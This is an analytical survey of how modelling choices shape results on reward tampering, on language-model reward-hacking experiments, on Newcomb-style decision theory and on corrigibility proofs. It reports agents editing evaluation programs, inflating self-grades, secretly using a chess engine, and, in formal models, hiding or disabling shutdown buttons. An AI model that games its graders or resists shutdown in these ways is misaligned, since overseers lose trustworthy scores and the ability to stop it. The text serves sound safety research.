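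The standard agent's best policy is the same in both models. If the agent has the same observations in each, every policy available in one is available in the other and produces each sequence of events with the same probability. Each sequence also yields the same rewards, by the definition of r. Each policy therefore has the same expected total reward in both models, and the best one still flips the diamond parameter and gathers everything. The paper's pseudocode for the standard agent reflects this, since it uses only predictions of future rewards, not the reward parameters.

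The folded model cannot represent the fact that this policy involves tampering. Stepping on a flipping square changes one component of the state, pushing a rock changes another, and both can raise later rewards. A board game with the same squares, moves and points could have rules that invite players to choose which objects score, so flipping a parameter would be ordinary play rather than tampering. Its Markov decision process would be identical to the folded model, so any test that used only states, actions and rewards would give the same result for both.

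Everitt and colleagues say that tampering cannot be determined in a standard Markov decision process, because it depends on the intended conditions and on which part of the environment people interpret as a reward function. The label is still not arbitrary, just as there is a fact about who owns a car even though nobody can tell from its movements whether the driver stole it.

Folding the model removes the proposed fixes as well as the label. A current-reward agent evaluates future states with the present reward function, which requires separate variables for the state and the reward function. In the folded model the only reward function is r, which is the same at every time, so an engineer who followed the instruction "evaluate the future with the current reward function" would build the standard agent, which tampers. Direct learning has no counterpart, because the folded model has no variable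 for what the designers intended. The private assumption cannot be stated either, because a single variable now stands for both ends of the missing arrow.

Recovering the fixes requires splitting the state again, and the scoreboard example shows that not every split works. In practice, the right split is often clear because the reward function is usually a program with definite inputs and outputs. Engineers can copy the current version and run it on predicted states. The choice is harder when the reward comes from human raters or when a system grades its own work.

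### Tampering with the inputs

A reward program can receive misleading information even if nobody has altered the program. A self-driving car rewarded for reaching its destination might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be there already. Everitt and colleagues model this with another parameter, which describes how the observations depend on the task-relevant features of the state. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, such as the change in a camera's view when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it moves the relationship outside the range the designers intended.

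In a second version of the gridworld, the agent's view covers only four squares at a time, and the reward is calculated from that view. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. With four fake diamonds in place, it can visit the goal area and earn as much reward as it would for four real ones.

Whether the agent has tampered with the observation depends on which parts of the state count as "task-relevant". A complete description of the state would include the pictures on the lens. The camera shows whatever is in front of it, both before and after the agent adds a picture, so the relationship between the complete state and the observation never changes. The tampering appears only in a coarser model, whose state includes the diamonds but not the pictures.

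The modeller also has to decide which parts of the system belong to the reward function and which belong to its input. Suppose one program sharpens the camera image and another counts the diamonds in it. If both programs belong to the reward function, a current-reward agent evaluates the future with today's copies of both, so it gains nothing by altering the sharpening program. If the sharpening program belongs to the input, the agent predicts the images that an altered program would produce and applies today's counting program to them. It may then gain by altering the sharpening program, and the current-reward design does not prevent this.

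One remedy for input tampering is a reward function that depends on the agent's entire history of observations and actions. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is always a reward function of this kind that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, walking right and then stopping. This has little practical value, because programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

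Bill Hibbard proposed a more promising remedy in 2012, which bases the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can predict that the diamond is not real, so the picture need not change its beliefs about how many diamonds there are. But the reward function then has to take the agent's internal representation of those beliefs as input, and the same belief can be stored in different ways. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9).

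Suppose that state 1 means "the diamond is in the goal area" and the reward is the first number in the pair. With the original predictive model, the agent earns 0.9 when it is 90% confident that the diamond is in place. If further training reverses the order of the numbers, the same belief earns 0.1 even though the world has not changed, and the agent can instead earn 0.9 by making sure that the diamond is probably somewhere else.

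Renaming values is normally harmless, but it causes trouble here because the predictive model uses the new names while the reward function still uses the old ones. The engineers could restore the original objective by also changing the reward function to read the second number. A TI-considering agent may have an incentive to prevent the problem by preserving its predictive model, even when more training would make the model more accurate. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive if its reward function is fixed and its predictive model is private. Neither result shows whether the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly to begin with.

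### Measuring tampering in language models

Researchers who test language models for tampering also have to decide where the task ends and the grader begins. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) drew this line between files in *RewardHackingAgents*. They gave language-model agents a folder that contained data, a training program and an evaluation program, and asked them to improve a test score. The tasks were credit risk, image recognition and sentiment classification. The agents could edit anything in the folder, including the evaluation program. Atinafu and Cohen checked for tampering by looking for changes to the evaluation program and comparing the reported score with a reference score. If the scores differed but there was no other evidence of interference, they recorded the run as inconclusive.

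Researchers tested two small open models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, in 240 runs per model under each of four sets of permissions. The agents tried to alter the evaluation in about half of the runs without being asked. When the evaluation program in the agents' folder determined the score, half of the runs ended in successful tampering. When the researchers used a protected copy outside the folder, none did, but the median running time rose by 25–31%. The attempt rate is only a rough measure of intent, because any edit to the evaluation program counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. It also pools two types of agent, so one of them may account for most of the attempts.

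In this experiment, the evaluation program is the implemented reward function and the rest of the folder is the state. Reading the test answers during training changes neither the program nor its report, so Atinafu and Cohen count it separately as leakage. They recorded no attempts at it in these runs. The protected copy removes the arrow from the agent's actions to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues doubt that this kind of isolation will keep working as agents become more capable, so they look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

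Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, place the boundary of the reward function inside the model's own output. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of one's own reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions. In the first, the models answered a question and then graded their answer from 0 to 1, and this grade was the reward. In the second, the models still graded themselves, but an external check determined the reward. In the third, the external check determined the reward and the models did not grade themselves.

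The effect was largest on news summarization. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the group without self-grading, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the remaining 0.37 came from tying the reward to the grades.

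The result fits both of Everitt and colleagues' categories. If the reward function is the rule "the reward equals the grade", it never changed, and the model learned to give it false input. If the reward function is the model's way of grading answers, training changed the function itself.

Africa and Ting also prove a theorem that predicts the inflation. They call an action task-focused if it affects the reward signal only by changing the state. Suppose some other action always earns the maximum reward of 1, while every task-focused action earns at most some b below 1. Then the other action is better than any task-focused one by at least 1 − b.

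Whether this theorem applies depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state contains the text the model has just written, including the grade, then writing "1" affects the reward only by changing the state, so it counts as task-focused. Task-focused actions can therefore earn the maximum reward, so no suitable b exists and the theorem does not apply, even though the model earns the same reward by writing the same grade.

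With more capable models, the wording of the instructions can change where the line is drawn. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test was of its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine available to it. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, also found that changing one sentence in a chess prompt sharply reduced cheating. Using an engine does not alter the grader, so it is not tampering, but judging it requires the same kind of decision, here whether a tool is part of the player.

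Phan and colleagues address this by giving every task a context in which common sense calls for honest work. Looking up an existing proof may be fine for an ordinary request, but it is cheating in a job interview, even if the files are identical. These expectations play the same role as the intended conditions in the rocks-and-diamonds example. Judged by these expectations, nine current agents had overall cheating rates ranging from 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 77.9% (Grok 4.7).

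Some cases remain hard to classify even under a detailed rule. The engineering benchmark *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts altering the evaluation machinery as an exploit, but its auditors left out eleven borderline cases. In one kind, an agent edited a copy of a checker and used the copy for measurements during development. This is tampering if "the checker" means the code, but not if it means the particular file that determines the score.

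## Newcomb's problem and the division into acts and states

Decision theorists study how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. They test their theories on short invented cases. To apply a theory to a case, they must first divide the case into acts and states of the world. The answer to the most famous case, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960, appears to depend on that division.

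An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. Her predictions have been correct for 99% of people who took one box and 99% of people who took both. The agent knows all this and cares only about money.

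### Two tables for one problem

A decision table has a row for each act, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell. The obvious states are "full" and "empty", which describe the opaque box:

| | Full | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in each column. One act dominates another if it does better in every state, and there seems to be no reason to choose a dominated act.

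The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also gives a table whose states describe the prediction:

| | Predicted correctly | Predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates here. Suppose the modeller also treats these states as independent of the act, so that the prediction has a 99% chance of being correct whatever the agent does. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000), and taking both is worth $11,000 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000).

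The tables describe the same four possibilities in different coordinates. Anyone who knows the act can work out from "full" or "empty" whether the prediction was correct, and vice versa. "Predicted correctly" combines the act with a fact the agent can no longer affect, much as the variable A in the button example combined a button press with a coin toss.

### Which states a table may use

Some decision tables are clearly bad. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and uses the states "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying is more fun in both states, so it dominates studying. The student has overlooked that studying makes passing more likely.

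Decision theorists therefore require the states to be independent of the acts, but they disagree about what kind of independence this means.

- Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, so learning which act the agent chose must not change the probability of a state. "Full" fails this test, because its probability is 0.99 given one box and 0.01 given both. "Predicted correctly" passes.
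- Causal decision theorists require that the act have no influence on the state. "Full" passes, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. "Predicted correctly" fails, because the prediction is already fixed and the agent's act determines whether it turns out to be correct.

As Schwarz observes, each camp accuses the other of the student's mistake.

Evidential decision theorists can avoid choosing a table by using a formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

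EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S),

where the sum runs over the states S. With "full" and "empty", one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and both are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With "correctly" and "wrongly", the formula adds up the same products in a different order. The result is the same for any partition, meaning any list of states of which exactly one is true, provided that the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, presents Jeffrey's theory as an improvement on the earlier one by the statistician Leonard Savage, because it also works when the states depend on the acts.

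Invariance alone does not make the formula right. Causal decision theorists object that it measures how welcome the news of an act would be, when an agent should care about what the act brings about. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis used states that he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete claim about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Newcomb's problem has two. Under one of them the opaque box yields a million whichever act the agent chooses, and under the other it yields nothing. The expected utility of an act is then

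EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K),

where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses, and their probabilities do not vary with the act. If the box is full with probability p, one box is worth $1,000,000p and both are worth $1,000 more.

Lewis pointed out that this formula gives bad results with other partitions. If a student cares only about passing, and the states are "pass" and "fail", the formula always assigns studying and not studying the same value, because each state already fixes the result. Other causal decision theorists can use any table because they weight each state by the probability that it *would* hold if the agent performed the act. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction would be correct with probability p if the agent took one box, and with probability 1 − p if it took both. With these weights, the second table again gives $1,000,000p for one box and $1,000 more for both.

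Each theory therefore gives a single answer once its formula is stated carefully. The remaining dispute is about which kind of dependence matters. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with a million. Causal decision theorists reply that those people had better options. Schwarz notes that people who fly business class are richer than other passengers, but that flying business class would not make anyone rich. He also imagines a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes, so the agent already knows what a better-informed adviser would recommend.

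It can also be unclear which facts an act cannot affect. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the initial conditions together fix every act. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow nevertheless wants to say that if an agent had chosen differently, the laws would still have held, and that the initial conditions would have been the same. He derives each claim from a separate small causal model. One has variables for the act and the laws, and the other has variables for the act and the initial conditions. His rules prohibit a model with all three variables because some combinations of their values are impossible. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz objects that an agent who follows this theory should accept a bet on the laws and a bet on the initial conditions, but gets no verdict on a single bet that combines them.

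### Small worlds

All these calculations assume that an act and a state together determine everything the agent cares about. Savage, who set out the classic version of expected utility theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), saw that this is demanding, because a full list of states would have to cover every uncertainty in the agent's life. In practice people use what he called a small world, which ignores most distinctions, so its outcomes are gambles in a larger world. For example, a car buyer might treat a sedan, a convertible and the unspent money as three certain outcomes, though the convertible may be worth having only if the buyer manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm.

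This can distort the beliefs that a modeller attributes to someone. Suppose a woman thinks high and low inflation are equally likely, and that a dollar will buy half as much if inflation is high. A bet that pays $100 if inflation is high is then worth as much to her as one that pays $50 if it is low. An economist who uses sums of money as the outcomes in a small world, and assumes each sum has the same value in every state, will infer that she gives high inflation a probability of 1/3. Every choice she makes between such bets will fit this model. The economist would find the error only by including what the money buys in the outcomes. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled this way in practice, but he admitted he had no usable test for it.

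The tables for Newcomb's problem are small worlds too, because they leave out how the predictor makes her predictions. Her method doesn't change the amounts in the cells, but some decision theorists think it affects what the agent should do.

### Is a decision an intervention?

A causal graph can include how the predictor makes her prediction. Suppose she has examined the agent's policy, here its physical disposition to take one box or two. The policy results from the agent's algorithm, the abstract computation it carries out.

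```
algorithm --> policy --> act -------------+
                |                         |
                v                         v
            prediction --> contents --> money
```

Learning that the agent took one box provides evidence about its policy, and therefore about the prediction and the contents. Setting the act by intervention cuts the arrow from policy to act, so it provides no such evidence. *Conditioning and Intervening* (Glymour and Meek, 1994) used this difference to reinterpret the debate. On its account, evidential and causal decision theorists can both use Jeffrey's formula and share the same standard of rational choice, but they disagree about the factual question of whether an agent intervenes on its own act when it decides. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* adopts this account as a starting point.

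Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for this proposal. Suppose the agent's brain completely determines its act, and the predictor makes mistakes only because her scan of it is blurry. An intervention in the technical sense requires an influence on the act that is independent of its usual causes. No such influence exists here, yet the agent still faces a choice, as a robot would.

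Alternatively, random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles might sometimes change the act. These fluctuations count as interventions, but the agent does not control them, so it would be strange for the agent to evaluate its options by supposing that one had occurred.

The remaining problem, which Schwarz credits to Reuben Stern, arises when the agent is unsure which causal model is correct. Suppose two models are equally likely, and in both an intervention has no effect on the agent's health. One model gives the intervention and good health a probability of 0.9 each, and the other gives them a probability of 0.1 each. An intervention would be evidence for the first model, so it would raise the probability of good health from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent using Jeffrey's formula would intervene because of a correlation that it knows is not causal.

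Stern's remedy is to calculate expected utility separately within each causal model, then average the results, weighted by the agent's initial confidence in each model. Schwarz argues that this makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can use one causal model in which the opaque box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in each model, even if the agent conditions on its act in the ordinary way, so the right division into states gives the result that the intervention was supposed to give. This is Lewis's theory, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

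### Setting the policy or the algorithm

An agent could also compare its options by supposing a change further back in the graph. With p again standing for the probability that the opaque box is full, the results in Newcomb's problem are:

| What the agent sets | What changes as a result | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Money | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Policy | Act, prediction, contents, money | $990,000 | $11,000 |
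| Algorithm | Policy and everything after it | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the policy and setting the algorithm lead to different actions when nobody examines the agent. Suppose the agent and an identical twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of a full box. The agent's policy has no effect on the twin, so an agent that sets its policy defects. But both twins run the same algorithm, so an agent that sets the algorithm compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates.

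In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend treating the algorithm's output as the variable the agent sets. An agent that follows their theory asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be a mistake to imagine one giving a different answer to a sum while the other's answer stays the same. They also deny that taking one box is a dominated act. An act is dominated if another does better with everything else held fixed, and they argue that decision theories differ on what to hold fixed. If the match between the algorithm and the prediction is held fixed, switching to two boxes loses money.

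Soares and Benja Fallenstein had already expressed doubts about the usual graphs in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They accept that treating an agent's action as a single node may be a convenient shortcut, but question whether it lets causal decision theory identify the best action.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) put these options into one framework, in which the policy is the mechanism variable for the act. They distinguish a physical intervention on the policy, which changes what one copy of the source code does, from a logical intervention, which changes what that code does wherever it runs. They also ask whether the agent takes its observations into account when it compares options.

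This last distinction matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. The table shows what six kinds of agent do, with the transparent case referring to an agent that sees a full box:

| What the agent supposes | Uses observations | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
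|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learns its act (evidential) | Yes | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| It sets its act (causal) | Yes | Both | Both | Defect |
| It sets its act, with logical effects | Yes | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| It learns its policy | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| It sets its policy | No | One box | One box | Defect |
| It sets its policy, with logical effects (functional) | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |

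With transparent boxes, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the $1,000,000 rarely sees it, and earns $11,000 on average. An agent that would leave the $1,000 when the other box is full, and take it when the other box is empty, earns an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

The transparent problem also shows that a bad choice of variables can make a case impossible. Suppose the predictor forecasts the act itself, and the agent decides to take one box if and only if the million is missing. Every prediction will then be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is 99% accurate. The graph of this version has a loop from the prediction to the act and back. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making predictions depend on the policy, so that the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to one particular observation, which is possible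 with any degree of accuracy.

MacDermott and colleagues also identify a weakness in functional decision theory, which is that nobody knows of an experiment that would measure the effects of a logical intervention. By contrast, researchers could in principle measure the effects of a policy by assigning policies at random to similar agents. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent could condition on its policy instead of using logical interventions. Conditioning requires only ordinary probabilities and gives the same answers as functional decision theory in all three problems.

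### Objections to setting the algorithm

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that a function's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. A mathematical falsehood implies everything, including that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible.

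Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This would amount to setting the policy, which can lead to a different choice than setting the algorithm's output, as one of his own examples shows. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the algorithm's output were "no children", the man would probably never have been born, so under functional decision theory he should have children. If he sets only his own policy, his father's decision stays the same, and he can avoid the misery by not having children. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts the conclusion that he should have children, on the grounds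 that agents who do so win overall.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill objects that there may be no fact about which algorithm an agent is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of positive results and leaves it off negative ones. If "−" means minus in that country, the calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if it means plus, the calculator runs the same algorithm as an ordinary one and only the notation differs. So renaming the values of a variable could change whether the predictor is running the agent's algorithm, and therefore how many boxes to take.

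The example is less damaging than it looks, because the display of a calculator that shows the negative of a sum still depends on the sum. An agent needs to know how the prediction varies with its output, and it can still know this if the notation changes. MacAskill's broader point is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, under different interpretations. If part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, supposing a different output would also mean supposing a different economy. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, replies in the comments that such problems affect other decision theories too, and that functional decision theory is at least an attempt to address them.

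MacAskill also observes that a predictor need not model an algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she could base her prediction on nationality. Changing the algorithm would then not change the prediction, and functional decision theorists would have to take both boxes. Demski has suggested accepting this result, which follows from the graph because there would no longer be a path from the algorithm to the prediction. MacAskill thinks it removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. He adds that there is no sharp line between a process that merely correlates with the agent's choice and one that predicts it, so a tiny physical change could switch the recommended act. Yudkowsky and Soares allow dependence to be weaker when the predictor's model is imperfect. The values of the two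 options would then change gradually, although the choice between them would still flip at some point, but they have no formula for measuring the dependence.

One of MacAskill's cases has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that would burn the agent to death, and taking the empty right one costs $100. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion has left a note saying that she put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to choose the right one. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, which MacAskill considers absurd because an agent that is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the best outcome. Demski replies that one should judge a policy by its average results over all the ways the situation could have turned out. A policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time, so by that standard it is better unless burning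 to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

Here MacAskill evaluates an act in a known situation, while Demski evaluates a policy before the situation arises. MacAskill proposes evaluating both, along with anything else of interest, by their causal effects. It could then be right to take two boxes and also right to become someone who takes one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a similar resolution by reading functional decision theory as a theory about commitments. The distinction between acts and policies explains much of the disagreement, but an agent facing the boxes without a prior commitment still has to choose whether to judge the act or the policy.

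### The smoking lesion and the felt desire

Evidential decision theory has a problem case of its own. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people want to smoke and gives a fatal cancer to 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer. Nearly everyone with the lesion smokes, and nearly everyone without it abstains. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000.

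The smoking lesion problem is Newcomb's problem with the terms renamed: "smoke" replaces "take both boxes", "abstain" replaces "take one box", and "survive" replaces "full". Jeffrey's formula therefore gives about $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. An evidential decision theorist seems bound to abstain, although abstaining would not prevent the cancer. Causal decision theorists smoke. So do functional decision theorists, because a lesion does not model anyone's algorithm and their graph has no path from the algorithm to the cancer.

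The philosopher Ellery Eells defended the evidential theory by adding a variable for the desire to smoke. The lesion causes smoking by causing this desire, which an agent can notice before deciding. An agent that notices the desire already has strong evidence of the lesion, and smoking provides no more. If the desire is a reliable sign of the lesion, the chance of survival is about 1% either way. Smoking is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, and abstaining is worth $10,000, so the evidential decision theorist smokes. This argument is called the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire.

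Both calculations use the same formula and the same facts about cancer. The verdict changes because the agent observes the new variable. If the graph included the desire but the agent could not detect it, the original probabilities and verdict would stand. The right encoding therefore depends on how well the agent knows its own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticize evidential decision theory, concede that the standard case is unfair to it because the case requires agents not to know their own desires. They add that in a population of evidential decision theorists nobody would smoke, so the correlation that worries the agent would not exist. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

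Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction, and the agent knows those beliefs and desires, then its choice provides no further evidence about whether the opaque box is full. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have found several gaps in this defence. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not choose on the basis of them, and that a theory of rational choice should cover these agents too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know what it wants but not how its wants produce its choices, so its choice could still reveal something new about the prediction. The theories can also disagree if the predictor understands the agent's decision-making better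 than the agent does, which is natural to assume of a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe another case in which they argue that self-knowledge does not help. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether this is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of the following holds:

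- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

She learns this rule from the letter. Given that she received it, she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay, so an evidential decision theorist compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. In the smoking case, the lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, and the agent can notice its influence through the desire to smoke. The termites and the payment have no common cause that an added variable could represent. They are linked only because she received a letter whose arrival depended on both.

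## Corrigibility proofs and what counts as shutdown

An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. Most goals give an agent some reason to resist, because it usually achieves less once it stops running. Researchers have tried to design agents without this reason and to prove that the designs work. Their models typically have a variable such as "the button is pressed", which can stand for several different events:

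```
wish --> press --> signal --> shutdown
```

A person wants the agent to stop and presses a button, the agent receives a signal, and the agent stops. Each step can fail. The agent might talk the person out of wanting it to stop, block the button, cut the wire, or stop while its copies keep running. A proof may rule out only some of these failures.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considered making the AI indifferent to the detonation instead. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this idea in a model where the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, and then takes a second action a₂. If o belongs to a set called Press, the shutdown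 button has been pressed.

The designers have a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
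5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down does not work. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the probability that someone presses the shutdown button is 0.5. The agent can give up 1 unit of normal work to hide the button, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or to alarm people, which raises it to 0.9.

| Payment for shutting down | Do neither | Hide the button | Alarm people |
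|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Indifference formula | 10 | 9 | 9 |

A low payment makes the agent hide the button and a high one makes it provoke a press. The last row uses the utility-indifference formula, which adjusts the payment to the agent's first action:

U = U_N if o is not in Press,
U = U_S + f(a₁) if o is in Press, where
f(a₁) = E[U_N | o not in Press; a₁] − E[U_S | o in Press; a₁].

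The first part of f adds the utility the agent would expect from normal work, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Each first action is therefore worth E[U_N | o not in Press; a₁], whatever the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent gives up no expected utility to change that probability, and that it chooses its first action as a U_N-maximizer would if it were certain there would be no press. Once the agent observes a press, it maximizes U_S, because f does not depend on the second action.

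### Which links the formula protects

The formula refers only to the signal. It protects the link from signal to shutdown, in the sense that an agent that receives the signal will do whatever U_S rewards. But it gives the agent no reason to keep the earlier links working. If cutting the wire from the button saves a little electricity, worth 0.1 to normal work, the agent will cut it.

Even if an agent shuts itself down when the button is pressed, other machines may keep running. Consider an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands lowers U_N by 0.1, and failing to do so lowers U_S by 1,000 if someone presses the button. The agent leaves the commands out because f adds the 1,000 back. Deciding what U_S should reward is also hard. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent that is halfway through a building should stop its machines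 at once, which could endanger people nearby, or spend days dismantling the work.

The formula can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or build a small arm that presses the button after tails. Watching gives an expected utility of 5. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | o not in Press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

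This result depends on which observations belong to Press. A modeller could split a press into "a person pressed" and "the arm pressed", and include only the first in Press. The arm's press then triggers no compensation, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. But the agent could still arrange for a person to press after tails, for instance by committing to do something destructive. Redefining Press in terms of the person's wish would again shift the incentive to an earlier cause, rewarding the agent for manipulating the wish.

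Soares and colleagues compare the arm to the choices of an evidential decision theorist. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help, but do not specify the details. One version would compensate the agent for what it would have earned from the same toss if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, this compensation is zero, so the arm is again worth only 5. The wire and the machinery would still be unprotected.

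### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot aims to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can take an action with unknown value U_a to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. They prove that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U_a could be either positive or negative.

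For example, let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Taking it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A rational human permits it only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is less than 2 once e exceeds 0.4. With these payoffs, the robot prefers deferring to acting as long as the human is less likely to make a mistake than the action is to be harmful. A robot that is 90% sure of its action stops deferring once e exceeds 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

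The theorem's variables are the value of the action, the robot's move and the human's reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against modelling the human as a chance event with fixed probabilities. If the human permits the action with probability p whatever its value, deferring is worth 2p, which is at most 2. This happens because the model has no arrow from the action's value to the human's reply. If the chance event depends on the value in the same way as the human's decision, the robot's numbers are the same as before, including 6 − 10e, so modelling the human as a chance event is harmless by itself.

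Merging the action's possible values into their average changes the result, although the same step leaves behaviour unchanged in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the agent cannot learn more about its reward function. After the merge, the robot is certain that the action is worth 2. Deferring is then worth 2(1 − e), so any chance of human error makes the robot bypass the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a robot that learns from preferences the human reports. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

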